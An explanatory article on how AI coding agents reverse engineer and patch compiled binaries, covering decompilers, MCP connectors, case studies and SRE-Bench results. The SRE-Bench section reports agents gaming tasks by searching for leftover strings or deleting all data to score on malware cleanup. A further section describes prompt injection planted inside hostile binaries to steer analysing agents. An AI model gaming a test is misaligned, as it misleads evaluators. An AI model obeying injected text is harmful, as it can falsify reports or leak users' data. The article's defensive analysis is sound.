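# Using AI coding agents to patch binaries without source code: capabilities and security implications

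## Compiled programs and why some are patched without source code

Binary patching means changing a compiled program without using its source code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a given kind of processor executes. Most software reaches its users only in this compiled form, called a binary. To fix a flaw in a binary, someone has to work out what the program does and how (reverse engineering), find the faulty instructions, change them without breaking the surrounding code, and check that the rest of the program still works. For decades a small number of specialists did this by hand. Language models that can operate software tools now do parts of the work. Attackers can use the same skills, for instance to work out which flaw a vendor's patch fixed.

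### From source code to bytes

An undated essay, *Editing binaries*, uses a program small enough to follow instruction by instruction. Its core is a single decision in C:

```c
if (argc > 1) printf("got an arg\n"); else printf("no args\n");
```

Here `argc` is a variable, a named place for a value. It holds the number of words in the command that started the program, including the program's own name. `printf` is a function, a block of code that other code can call by name, and it comes from a library that somebody else wrote. The compiler turns the text into a file of machine code. A second tool, the linker, joins that file to others and to the libraries, and settles where each piece will sit relative to the rest. Four of the resulting instructions, for the x86 processors found in most PCs, look like this:

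| Address | Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x100000ef6 | 81 7d f8 01 00 00 00 | `cmpl $1, -8(%rbp)` | Compares a stored number with 1 |
| 0x100000efd | 0f 8e 16 00 00 00 | `jle 0x100000f19` | If it is 1 or less, skips ahead to the "no args" code |
| 0x100000f03 | 48 8d 3d 4c 00 00 00 | `leaq 76(%rip), %rdi` | Puts the address of the text "got an arg" in a register |
| 0x100000f0c | e8 23 00 00 00 | `callq 0x100000f34` | Calls `printf` |

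An address is the number of a position in memory. Registers, such as `rdi` and `rbp`, are a few small storage cells inside the processor. The stack is a region of memory where each running function keeps its local variables and the address the processor should return to when the function ends. The expression `-8(%rbp)` refers to the stack slot eight bytes below the address in `rbp`. The compiled code uses this location in place of the name `argc`.

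The byte 01 in the first row is the 1 from the source. The essay changes it to 06 in a hex editor, a program for viewing and altering raw bytes. The edited program prints "no args" when it gets two arguments and "got an arg" when it gets eight. Few repairs are this easy. A longer instruction would not fit in the same space, and the rest of the program can't simply be moved to make room because many instructions refer to others by their distance. Sergey Bratus, who ran a research programme on the problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency, compares the usual way of updating software to having to "tear down & rebuild the house to remodel a room" (Bratus, in *New kinds of tools for maintaining and sustaining software and firmware*).

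### What compilation discards

Compiling removes a program's comments. It often also removes the names of variables and functions and much of the information about types, such as whether four bytes represent a whole number, a fraction or an address. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, describes several subtler losses. Loops and if-else choices become jumps. A data structure, such as a customer record with a name and a balance, leaves only traces like "read the four bytes that start 16 bytes past this address", with nothing to mark where the record begins or ends. Compilers also optimise code by copying short functions into the places that call them, repeating the body of a loop to save jumps, and reordering instructions. As a result, a function in the source may have no counterpart in the binary.

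Compilation cannot generally be reversed because it is many-to-one, as *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains. Different source texts can produce the same machine code, and no tool can tell from that code which one the programmer wrote.

Some names survive compilation unless someone removes them. A symbol table lists the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and optional debugging information links the machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. A binary with these removed is called stripped. *SK2Decompile* (2025) calls stripping standard practice and shows one piece of database code both ways. With symbols, function names such as `deadlock_search` and `increment_cycle_stats` show that the code finds operations stuck waiting for each other. Without them, the reader sees `sub_FFB80`, a label the analysis tool generated from the function's address.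 Vendors have a reason to strip their products, since missing names slow down competitors and attackers, but they also slow down anyone trying to repair the program just as much.

A stripped binary still contains everything the processor needs to run the program. Printed messages and numeric constants usually remain readable. If the program uses libraries stored in separate files, the names of the library functions it calls generally remain too, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to those libraries. If the linker has instead copied a library into the binary (static linking), stripping can remove those names as well.

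### Disassemblers and decompilers

A disassembler translates machine code into readable processor instructions, like those in the third column of the table above. Each instruction has a fixed meaning, so the translation is nearly one-for-one, though the tool can make mistakes where data is mixed in with the code. The output is long and shows little about what the code is for.

A decompiler goes further and produces code resembling C. Engineers built the first ones in the 1960s to move programs between incompatible machines. Today's analysts mostly use Hex-Rays, a commercial product from 2007, or Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released as free software in 2019. According to Kohli and colleagues, a decompiler usually starts by disassembling the code and rewriting it in a simpler intermediate language. It then traces how values move and where jumps lead, and applies rules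 of thumb to infer types and turn patterns of jumps back into loops and conditions.

Where the rules fail, the text contains placeholder types such as `undefined4` (four bytes of unknown kind), invented names such as `uVar1`, bare numeric offsets and many `goto` jumps. *SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `blake2b_init`, a function that prepares a cryptographic calculation. The original source fills in one record with named fields such as `digest_length` and `fanout`. The decompiled version has seven separate arrays instead, with names like `v4` and `s`, and the named limit `BLAKE2B_OUTBYTES` appears only as its value, `0x40` (64). The logic is intact, and a patient reader can follow it. But a compiler might arrange the seven arrays differently in memory from the original record, and then other functions that expect the record would read the wrong bytes.

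Researchers increasingly use language models to improve decompiler output or replace the decompiler. Of the 394 studies that Shimane and colleagues classified by method, 117 used machine learning, mostly to recover names, tidy finished output or translate directly from binary to source. The results are easier to read, but Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can write flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the binary. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that conventional decompilers expose what they failed to resolve. Readers can see that `uVar1` is a placeholder, but they may not notice when a model has invented a plausible name.

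### Memory-safety errors

Many of the flaws that people want to patch are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads, writes, allocates or releases memory in ways its developers did not intend. In C, the programmer has to keep every memory access within bounds. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data, either on the stack or on the heap (the region for data that can outlive a single function call). A use-after-free happens when a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold other data. The damage ranges from a crash to an attacker running their own code. The *Secure by Design Alert* issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because the means of preventing them are well known.

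A buffer overflow in Equation Editor, an old component of Microsoft Office, could let an attacker start other programs. Equation Editor copied text from documents into fixed-size buffers without checking the length. In 2017 the security firm Embedi built an exploit, an input that uses a flaw to gain control. Its overlong text ran past the buffer and overwrote the return address on the stack with the address of a call to `WinExec`, a Windows function that starts other programs. When Equation Editor's function finished, the processor jumped to that call. A length check, which takes only a few instructions, would have prevented the overflow.

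### Why anyone patches without the source

A vendor would normally add that check to the source code, rebuild the program and ship the new version. Microsoft appears to have edited the Equation Editor binary instead. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, compared the fixed file with the old one, built in November 2000. Five functions had changed, yet every function was still at the same address, whereas recompiling would have moved some of them. Microsoft's reason is unknown. Many readers assumed that the company had lost the source code. One commenter, who claimed to have made such patches at Microsoft, said that rebuilding the full set of tests for old software takes so much work that a very specific change to the binary is often the better choice.

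After researchers reported eight more flaws, Microsoft removed Equation Editor from Office in January 2018, and people with old documents could no longer edit their formulas. Kolsek's company, 0patch, continued to issue fixes for it. *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life* (Kolsek, 2018) also makes the general case, using the example of a $500,000 MRI scanner whose hardware will last 20 years. Its owner will not want to scrap it after ten because the maker of its operating system has stopped sending updates. Kolsek has a commercial interest in this argument, but hospitals and factories do face this problem.

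Sometimes a vendor is willing to patch a program but cannot rebuild it. According to DARPA's *AMP* page, on the Assured Micropatching programme that Bratus ran, this happens when the exact version of the source is lost, nobody wrote down how to build it, or the original development tools are gone. Even with the source, a newer compiler can produce a binary that no longer fits the system around it, which means extensive retesting. Critical software then stays unpatched for months or years. DARPA (2019) described the alternative at the time as engineers writing each patch by hand, slowly and with little assurance that the system would keep working. The programme aimed to produce micropatches, which change as few bytes as possible so that their effects are easier to check. DARPA reported in 2025 that the programme had produced them for known flaws in embedded systems (computers built into other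 equipment) and cut testing and deployment from months to days.

A commercial program often bundles its own copy of an open-source library, and that copy stays unchanged when the library's maintainers fix a flaw. According to Dai and colleagues, the public fix may not help because the program depends on that particular version, its build environment is impossible to recreate, or the vendor has customised the library so heavily that the fix no longer matches.

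Makers of routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network stop issuing updates while the equipment still works. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed attackers use such devices as a way into networks. It advises owners to replace them and does not cover patching them without the maker. The advice to replace is probably right for a router that costs little, but it is much harder to follow for a truck engine controller or the scanner in Kolsek's example.

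Some binary edits have nothing to do with security. *Editing binaries* describes a startup that accidentally sent its users a broken test version of its software. Its updater accepted only higher version numbers, so the company spent an hour rebuilding the last good version under a new number, while the broken one spread to 2% of users. Changing the number in the existing good binary would have taken a minute and, by the essay's estimate, limited the spread to 0.06% of users.

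*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench, cites CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It reports that 46.5% of them come from vendors that do not release source code. This figure indicates how often outsiders must work from a binary to study an exploited flaw, but not how often they must write the patch themselves, since many of those vendors issue their own.

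### What a coding agent adds

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An analyst can paste a decompiled function into a chat window and get back an explanation, perhaps with a suggested fix. But the model cannot look up other functions that the analyst did not paste, even if the answer depends on them, and it cannot run the program to check its explanation.

A coding agent can do both. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and coding agents as those that can execute code as well as write it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a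 tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

When an agent works on a binary, the tool it calls might be a disassembler, a script that overwrites six bytes, or the program itself, run on an input that used to crash it. The main product is a changed file on disk, and a wrong guess about what a function does may show up as a failed run. Each tool result adds to the text the model must process at the next step, which limits the loop because that text must fit within the model's context window. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the window; Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. A large program decompiles to far more text than a window holds, so an agent must choose which functions to read.

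## How a coding agent works through a binary

A coding agent chooses which functions to read much as a human analyst does. It gets an overview of the binary, picks a function that looks relevant, and then reads the functions connected to it. The steps below are in their usual order, but agents often return to an earlier step when a result contradicts an assumption.

### The loop, step by step

The agent first identifies the type of file. The opening bytes usually show the format (a Windows program, a Linux program, an Android package) and the processor the file was built for. In reagent, a small project that cynik built in seven hours at a hackathon, one agent directs four specialists. The triage specialist always goes first, checking the format, processor type, security features and readable strings.

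The agent next imports the binary into an analysis tool such as Ghidra. The tool needs the processor type and the memory address the program will occupy when it runs. Ordinary desktop program files include this information, but a dump of a game cartridge or a router's memory chip may not, in which case someone has to supply it. The tool then marks where each function starts and records every reference from one piece of code to another or to data. The agent can use these records, called cross-references, to look up which functions call a given function instead of searching for them.

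The agent then lists the functions and strings. In a stripped binary, most functions have only placeholder labels like `sub_1800024FC`, so the strings are often the best starting point. For instance, the agent can follow cross-references from an error message about a malformed header to the code that prints it, which is probably near the code that reads the header. The names of imported library functions help in the same way.

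The agent then decompiles one function and reads it together with its callers (the functions that call it) and its callees (those it calls). REA's *Reverse Engineering for Your Coding Agent* illustrates this by investigating why Windows Calculator gives 220 for 200 + 10%. The code for the % key compares a number with `0x5b` and `0x5c`, the program's codes for division and multiplication, and jumps elsewhere if either matches. The instructions that follow therefore handle other operators, such as plus. They load the constant `0x64`, which is 100, and call several functions that have only addresses for names, so the reader has to open them to see that one of them divides. This suggests that after a plus sign, the key takes a percentage of the first number, so 10% becomes 20.

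Anyone can test this one by typing other sums into Calculator, such as 50 + 10%, which should give 55. When the behaviour doesn't show on the screen, the agent can use a debugger, which pauses a running program at a chosen instruction and displays its registers and memory. Running a binary catches many of the wrong guesses an agent makes from reading its code. In cynik's view, a run can also prove a guess, but that goes a little too far because a run only shows what happens with the inputs somebody tried.

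Finally, the agent writes down what it has learned. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published the prompts from an experiment with IDA Pro, the commercial disassembler that the Hex-Rays decompiler belongs to. Talos told the model to start at the program's entry point, follow every call, add a short summary to each function, correct variable types and replace generated names with descriptive ones. It also gave the model a tool for converting numbers between hexadecimal and decimal, and forbade it to convert them without the tool. Once the agent has renamed `sub_1800024FC`, the new name appears in the decompiled code of every function that calls it, which makes those functions easier to read.

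### Connecting the model to the tools

Ghidra and IDA Pro predate language models and were designed for people using a mouse and keyboard. There are three common ways to give a model access to them.

The most discussed way to connect a model to a disassembler is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which models call tools. In the setup that Cisco Talos describes, a plugin inside the disassembler carries out operations such as "decompile this function" or "rename this variable". A separate program, the MCP server, lists these operations as tools and describes how to use each one. The analyst's chat program or coding agent, the MCP client, puts that list into the model's prompt. When the model requests a tool, the request passes through the server to the plugin, and the result comes back as text. The model can't use an operation that the server doesn't offer, unless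 it can reach the same function some other way.

Several such servers exist for Ghidra. *Ghidra MCP vs REA* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares three of them based on their documentation. GhidraMCP is the simplest to start with, pyghidra-mcp suits projects with many binaries or without a graphical interface, and ghidra-mcp has the most tools and needs the most configuration.

Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) offers a wider range of tools through one server. According to its documentation (morluto, *REA*), it can use Ghidra, IDA, Hopper (another commercial disassembler) or Kuna for machine code, and it handles Android apps, firmware, websites and dozens of other targets. Each result includes the evidence behind it and a list of what the tool could not resolve. The analysis runs on the user's machine, but the results go to whichever company runs the model, which matters to anyone working on a client's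 confidential software.

In October 2026, REA went from under 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub to more than 240,000 in eight days, according to Cochrane's *Reverse Engineer Anything #1880* (2026). Cochrane also points out that REA is a connector to existing tools, and that several of the most impressive demonstrations credited to it did not use it. Simple jobs may not need it. In a test on a simple app, an agent that had only screenshots did almost as well as one with REA, according to Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026). This is only one test on an easy target, but it is a reason to be careful about crediting the connector with what the model can do without it. The result probably means less for patching, because a screenshot can show what an app does but not which instruction fails to check a length.

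A coding agent can also work without MCP, because it can run shell commands and so use any analysis tool that accepts scripts. In another experiment, Cisco Talos connected Claude Code to vbdec, a disassembler for programs written in Visual Basic 6. Windows lets a running program expose its internal objects to other programs, and vbdec exposes all its analysis of the open file this way. The researchers gave Claude Code a short briefing and 90 files describing those objects, and it wrote small scripts to query the objects.

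Claude Code was asked to reconstruct one function of a program called PDFStreamDumper. Before finishing, it worked out the purpose of the smaller functions that this function depended on and named them. The result had substantially the same control flow as the source, though it was not an exact copy. The agent also exported statistics on every function into a database of more than 600 rows. A one-line query then lists every function that calls `RtlMoveMemory`, which copies blocks of memory. That list is useful early in a search for buffer overflows.

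The third way is to run the disassembler once, export everything it found, and let the agent work on the exported files. Coding agents are good at reading folders full of code, but marcosd4h, in *Making Compiled Binaries Accessible to AI Coding Agents*, found that plain text files were not enough for a Windows service and the 43 DLLs (library files) that its process loads. The agent explained individual functions well, but it often got lost or missed a connection when tracing a chain of five calls through three of the libraries.

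The exported code lacks the structure that agents use to navigate a normal project. Source files normally name the files they depend on and share definitions of their data types, so a search tool can jump from a call to the function it refers to. The export script groups decompiled functions into files more or less arbitrarily, so the agent resorts to searching for text, which is a poor way to follow calls. Adding large JSON (structured text) files with all the cross-references didn't solve the problem, because the agent often failed to match their contents to the code.

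### The analysis database as memory

Databases that the agent could query worked for marcosd4h, whose tool, DeepExtractIDA, writes one SQLite database for each binary. The database contains the decompiled code, the machine instructions, the strings and a table of calls, with a caller and a callee in each row. To find everything that can reach a function, the agent runs a script that searches this table. The result takes up a few lines of the context window, whereas the functions themselves might take up thousands.

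Models reason less well as their context windows fill with irrelevant text, a problem that marcosd4h calls context rot. Much of a binary is irrelevant to any given question. marcosd4h estimates that 30 to 60 percent of a typical Windows DLL is standard library code. DeepExtractIDA's scripts label the library functions so that the agent can skip them. In longer jobs, scripts save their full results to disk and return only a summary. When a job requires reading a lot of code, the main agent passes it to a second agent, which has its own context window and sends back its conclusions. When the agent works through a batch of, say, 50 functions, it ticks them off in a text file. If it stops early, a small program checks the file and restarts the agent. marcosd4h describes the system as experimental.

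Ghidra and IDA Pro store function names and comments in a database, which an agent can use to keep notes. If the agent works out that a function checks passwords and renames it accordingly, then in a later session, starting with an empty context window, it will see the new name in every function that calls it. The name also survives when the harness shortens a long conversation to make room. In a program with thousands of functions, a session can hold only a fraction of them at a time, so the agent has to build up its understanding of the whole program in the database.

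Cisco Talos ran into problems when a model had to keep too much in its context window. Its first experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, with Devstral, a smaller model that ran on a desktop computer. Both analyzed an old sample of the IcedID malware with only about 37 functions. When told to go through all the functions that still had generated names, Devstral repeatedly stopped after about a dozen, so the researchers had to enter the same prompt several times. They suspect that the software running the model had cut off text that no longer fitted, including part of the instructions. Claude finished in one go and wrote more detailed comments, but this one prompt cost $13.24. Even a simple question can use several hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), because the tool descriptions and earlier output count too. Newer models have different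 prices and limits.

### From an unknown file to a changed program

*Reverse engineering River Raid with Claude, Ghidra, and MCP* describes a complete case from 2025, in which Strzaliński wanted unlimited lives in River Raid, an Atari game from the 1980s. The entire program, including graphics and sound, takes up 8 kB. He renamed the file `a.rom` and told Ghidra only that the processor was a 6502, so that Claude would have no hints.

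Claude first asked for the file's MD5 hash, a fingerprint it could have compared with those of known cartridges, but the MCP server had no tool for computing one. Ghidra had also loaded the program at address `$0000` (the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number), whereas Atari cartridges start at `$A000`, so the cross-references were broken. Claude noticed the error and identified the right address, but it had no tool for moving the program, so Strzaliński moved it by hand, first to `$8000` by mistake and then to `$A000`.

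Claude then recognised the machine as an Atari 8-bit computer from the fixed addresses the code uses to control the graphics and sound chips. But when Strzaliński asked which game it was, Claude confidently misidentified it as Centipede.

The mistake did not affect the edit. Claude looked for code that loads a number, subtracts one and stores the result, and found the place where the game takes away a life. The subtraction is a single instruction, `DEY`, with the byte value `$88`. Claude's fix replaced it with `NOP` (`$EA`), an instruction that does nothing, so that the game stores the number of lives unchanged. Both instructions are one byte long, so nothing else had to move.

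The server couldn't write to the file, so Strzaliński changed the byte with a shell command. He then started the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer. When he crashed into a bridge on purpose, the counter stayed at three.

Claude found the right byte among some 8,000, while a person who didn't normally use disassemblers did the loading, editing and testing. This division of labour was largely due to the server's short list of tools. A coding agent with a shell could have computed the hash and changed the byte itself, and might have tested the result as well. It would still have needed someone to decide what to change, and one deliberate crash is a weak test for anything more important than a game. In *Reverse Engineering with Codex*, ndurner describes a similar division of labour, even though Codex could run its own tools. Codex largely automated the analysis of an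 Android app, but it needed help downloading the file and had to be given background information, such as how the finished replacement would be used.

### Wrong names and wrong decompiler output

The Centipede answer was easy to correct because Strzaliński knew the game, but a wrong name in an analysis database is harder to notice. Suppose an agent gives the name `validate_length` to a function that measures the length without checking it. An agent reading the calling code in a later session may mistake the call for a safety check and move on, and so might a human colleague.

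Cisco Talos found two causes of such errors. When the researchers gave Devstral a smaller context window, it invented more because the window held only part of the code it was describing. When a prompt mentioned that the file was malicious, the models interpreted every function as malicious, so the researchers left that out. With neutral prompts, both models' names came close to human analysts' names for the same functions. IcedID may have been an easy test, though, because analysts have documented it so thoroughly that those names could have been in both models' training data. The prompts also told the models to begin each new function name with `VIBE_`, so anyone who opens the database later can see which names came from a model and treat them as guesses.

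An agent can also go wrong by trusting the decompiler. Botmonster Tech describes how an agent using REA examined a function in DX-Ball, a 1996 Windows game, that turns a brick's position on the screen into a sound from the left or right speaker. The decompiled function had no input, even though it needed the brick's position. The agent checked the machine instructions and found that one of them, `FILD`, loaded a number from the stack, which was the input the decompiler had missed. The agent then found that the calling function computed this number as 20 plus 30 times the brick's column.

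The rest of the calculation was in the binary's constants. The function multiplies the position by 1.5625, subtracts 500 and scales the result by a stored setting. Before scaling, a position of 0 gives −500 and a position of 640 gives +500. The agent wrote this as six lines of C, and the new version agreed with the original in all 3,205 test cases. The decompiler's error was easy to notice here because a function that computes something from a position must get the position from somewhere. A wrong type or a missing minus sign would look plausible, and an agent that never compared the decompiled code with the instructions would have no reason to doubt it.

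### Text inside a hostile binary

A program's author chooses much of the text that an agent finds in the binary, including messages, any remaining function names, and the labels on parts of the file. That text ends up in the same prompt as the user's instructions, and a language model can't reliably tell the two apart. An attacker who expects an AI agent to examine a malicious program can therefore include sentences addressed to the agent. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow instructions its user never gave.

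*Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) finds that text inside a binary can influence what an agent using GhidraMCP reports about the file. Malware authors have tried this too. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites a malware prototype with an embedded prompt injection, which Check Point Research reported in June 2025, and macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers that SentinelLABS described a year later. In May 2026, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) noted that no earlier academic work had studied how to protect these agents from text inside executable files.

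At minimum, an attacker could get the agent to produce a false report, such as one that calls a malicious function harmless. The danger grows with the agent's permissions. An agent that can run shell commands might send files to a stranger or install something, and Cisco Talos lists the theft of confidential data and remote code execution among the possible consequences. Some of REA's tools run the program being examined, and REA doesn't ask for approval before each operation, so users have to set approval rules in the coding agent, as Botmonster Tech points out.

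Aleinikov recommends examining unknown malware on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or other secrets. This was good practice before language models, because analysis tools have flaws of their own. For example, the security firm Calif found that radare2, a free disassembler, could run text from a file's section names as commands. Radare2's developers have since fixed the flaw. Isolation limits the damage a manipulated agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent's report more accurate. An analyst still has to check the function's instructions before acting on a claim that the function is safe.

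## How well agents understand unfamiliar binaries

People tend to publish agents' successes, so examples like River Raid can't show how often agents fail. Measuring the failure rate requires many binaries that no model has seen, fixed questions about each one, and a way to mark the answers. Spence and colleagues introduced SRE-Bench in 2026, a test that uses much larger programs than earlier reverse-engineering tests for agents. The researchers work at universities, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the testing company Vals AI.

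### Programs written for one test

A model that read a program's source code in training may recognise the program from its binary and skip the analysis. *SRE-Bench*, a summary from Columbia University's DAPLab, points out that the model's score then partly reflects memory. Even a vague memory helps, because knowing that a file is a compressor reveals what most of its parts are for. Experts in reverse engineering therefore spent more than 5,000 hours writing all 19 SRE-Bench programs from scratch. The programs average 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go, and no two share source code. The authors keep them private and run other people's models on them on request. This keeps the programs out of training data, but outsiders can't inspect them.

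| Kind of program | Number | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | Work out an encrypted protocol from a client program and some partial recordings of its traffic, then write a client that takes a live server through every stage |
| Game | 4 | Find six hidden behaviours in a 20-floor dungeon game and submit the moves that trigger them |
| File format | 4 | Write a decompressor, given only the compressor, and restore six archives exactly |
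| Malware | 4 | Write a tool that undoes what a harmless imitation of malware did to a system, without damaging other data |
| Firmware | 3 | Take control of an invented microcontroller, in six stages |

The test set contains 262 binaries. Each program except the firmware has sixteen versions: eight compiled with different combinations of optimisation, symbol names and static linking, and eight with different protections against analysis. Each firmware program has two versions. Every binary has six tasks, 1,572 in all, which are marked automatically. An agent fully solves a binary only if it completes all six.

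Agents were also allowed to look for ways to cheat. In an early version of one program, an agent found a hidden behaviour just by searching for readable text, because the behaviour's internal name was still in the binary. In the malware tasks, agents could score points by deleting everything, so those tasks now include harmless data that the cleanup tool must leave alone. A tool that alters anything that was there before the infection gets no points. Malware cleanup is the closest of the five kinds of task to repair, and most models did worst on it.

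Writing large private programs is expensive, so Spence and colleagues tested whether it was necessary. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, the same compression task with three different programs, each compiled in the same eight ways. Both models solved every version of a small new compressor of about 1,100 lines, taking at most seven minutes and $1.60. They also solved every version of a public gzip encoder in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, in roughly ten minutes. With SRE-Bench's own compressor, Sol solved seven of the eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three. Each of those runs took about an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31.

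This evidence comes from one task and two models, but it suggests that an agent fixing a flaw in a bundled open-source library will probably find the code easier to understand than SRE-Bench scores indicate. A vendor's own code may be harder, particularly in programs with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, which SRE-Bench doesn't cover.

### Results under ordinary conditions

In the public part of the test, eight models ran in the same simple harness, with whatever safeguards ordinary customers get. Each run could last up to 500 steps and six hours. The agents had Ghidra, radare2, a debugger and other standard tools, but received no feedback on their scores.

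| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Mean score (of 6) | Cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 (82.3%) | 5.55 | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 (31.5%) | 3.69 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 (26.9%) | 2.58 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 (12.5%) | 1.91 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 (3.8%) | 1.02 | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 (0.8%) | 0.85 | $0.50 |
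| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 (0.9%) | 0.45 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.21 | $26.60 |

The percentages leave out runs without a gradable result, either because the model refused the task on safety grounds or because it ran out of context window. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page for the same test, counts such runs as zero. By that rule, Astra would have solved 57% of the binaries instead of 82%. Astra also has no graded results for games, its weakest area when tested without safeguards.

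Neither access to tools nor spending explains the differences between models. According to Vals AI, nearly every run included disassembly and decompilation, whether the model scored well or badly. Astra did better than Sol at a third of the cost, and DeepSeek's model outscored GLM-5.2 at about a fiftieth of the cost. Within a single model's results, many of the most expensive runs were on protected binaries that the agent never understood.

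### Several attempts, one answer

Spence and colleagues also report tests under conditions not available to customers. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, without cyber safeguards or budget limits. Each model made four attempts at every binary at the highest effort setting.

The results use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers can run n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate it for each task as follows:

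pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a binary and one succeeds, so n = 4 and c = 1:

- For k = 1, three of the four attempts are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 3/4, or 25%.
- For k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.
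- For k = 4, the only possible group is all four attempts. It includes the success, so pass@4 is 100%.

Averaged over all the binaries, Astra scored 88.0% pass@1 and 99.2% pass@4, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% and 98.1%. Sol (55.8% and 68.7%) and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (53.9% and 61.8%) scored much lower. The newest models tested date from about September 2026. Later ones may do better, although the best pass@4 scores leave little room for improvement.

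Scores from tests run with safeguards and limits are easy to confuse with scores from tests run without them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 88.0% next to 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The 12.5% matches Opus 5's score in the public test, which had safeguards and limits. Opus 5.5, a newer model tested without them, came within six points of Astra.

Scores also depend heavily on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Sol's pass@1 rose from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum effort. Astra scored 72.2% at medium effort and produced about a seventh as much text as Sol did at maximum effort.

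Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% means that at least one of its four answers was right for 99.2% of the binaries. It succeeded in all four attempts on 191 of the 262 binaries and in none on two. On the other 69 it gave both right and wrong answers, and for 13 of those, three of the four were wrong. Users don't have the private program that Spence and colleagues used to identify the right answers. A user who picked one of the four at random would be right 88% of the time, which is the pass@1 score. The researchers did not test whether an agent can pick out its own best attempt.

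Choosing the correct version is probably easier for some tasks than for others. In the file-format tasks, the binary is a working compressor, so an agent can compress a file with it and check whether the decompressor it wrote restores the file. Astra's pass@1 on these tasks was 98% or higher in all four languages. The games show no message when a player triggers a hidden behaviour, which makes a wrong answer harder to notice. On the games written in Rust, Astra's pass@1 was 35.9% and its pass@4 was 93.8%. The tasks differ in other ways, so the gap in pass@1 may not come from how easily an agent can check its answers. Still, anyone who asks an agent for four versions of a patch needs some way to test them to get much use from the extra three.

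### Missing names and optimised code

In SRE-Bench, optimisation and static linking each made almost no difference to the four strongest models' scores, even though human analysts find optimised code harder to read. Weaker models lost 17 to 41% of their score when the code was optimised.

Stripping hurt the weaker models more. Without names, the four weakest lost 50 to 71% of their score, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost 10 to 15% and Astra lost essentially nothing. Spence and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend more on names to work out what code does. Vendors usually strip the programs they ship, so a cheap model that does well on a test program with names intact may do much worse on a real one.

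Most models scored highest on programs written in C. The paper attributes this partly to the C-like output of decompilers and partly to training data. Rust and Go programs also contain more supporting code. Astra, however, averaged 5.22 out of 6 for C and 5.89 for Go, but it refused often, so those averages don't cover all the programs.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes a program's code hard to analyse without changing its behaviour. Companies use it to protect their products, and malware authors use it to delay analysts. One common method is packing, which encrypts or compresses the program and adds a small loader that restores it in memory. Another is virtualisation, which replaces ordinary machine code with instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter to run them. In both cases a disassembler shows the loader or the interpreter but not the code the analyst wants. Programs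 may also check for a debugger and quit if they find one.

A simple debugger check ends in a jump, which an analyst can overwrite much as Strzaliński overwrote one instruction in River Raid. The protections that Spence and colleagues wrote for SRE-Bench avoid this weakness. They encrypt the program in small pages and calculate each page's key partly from the results of checks, such as whether a debugger is attached and whether the code has been changed. A wrong result produces a wrong key, and the program fails without showing which check caused it. Some versions decrypt a page only when the program reaches it and encrypt it again later, and others get their keys from a licence server.

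A patient analyst with full control of the machine can still analyse a program protected this way, because the processor has to receive the real instructions at some point and the analyst can capture them. But this kind of protection hinders patching as well as reading, because changing a single instruction can invalidate a key.

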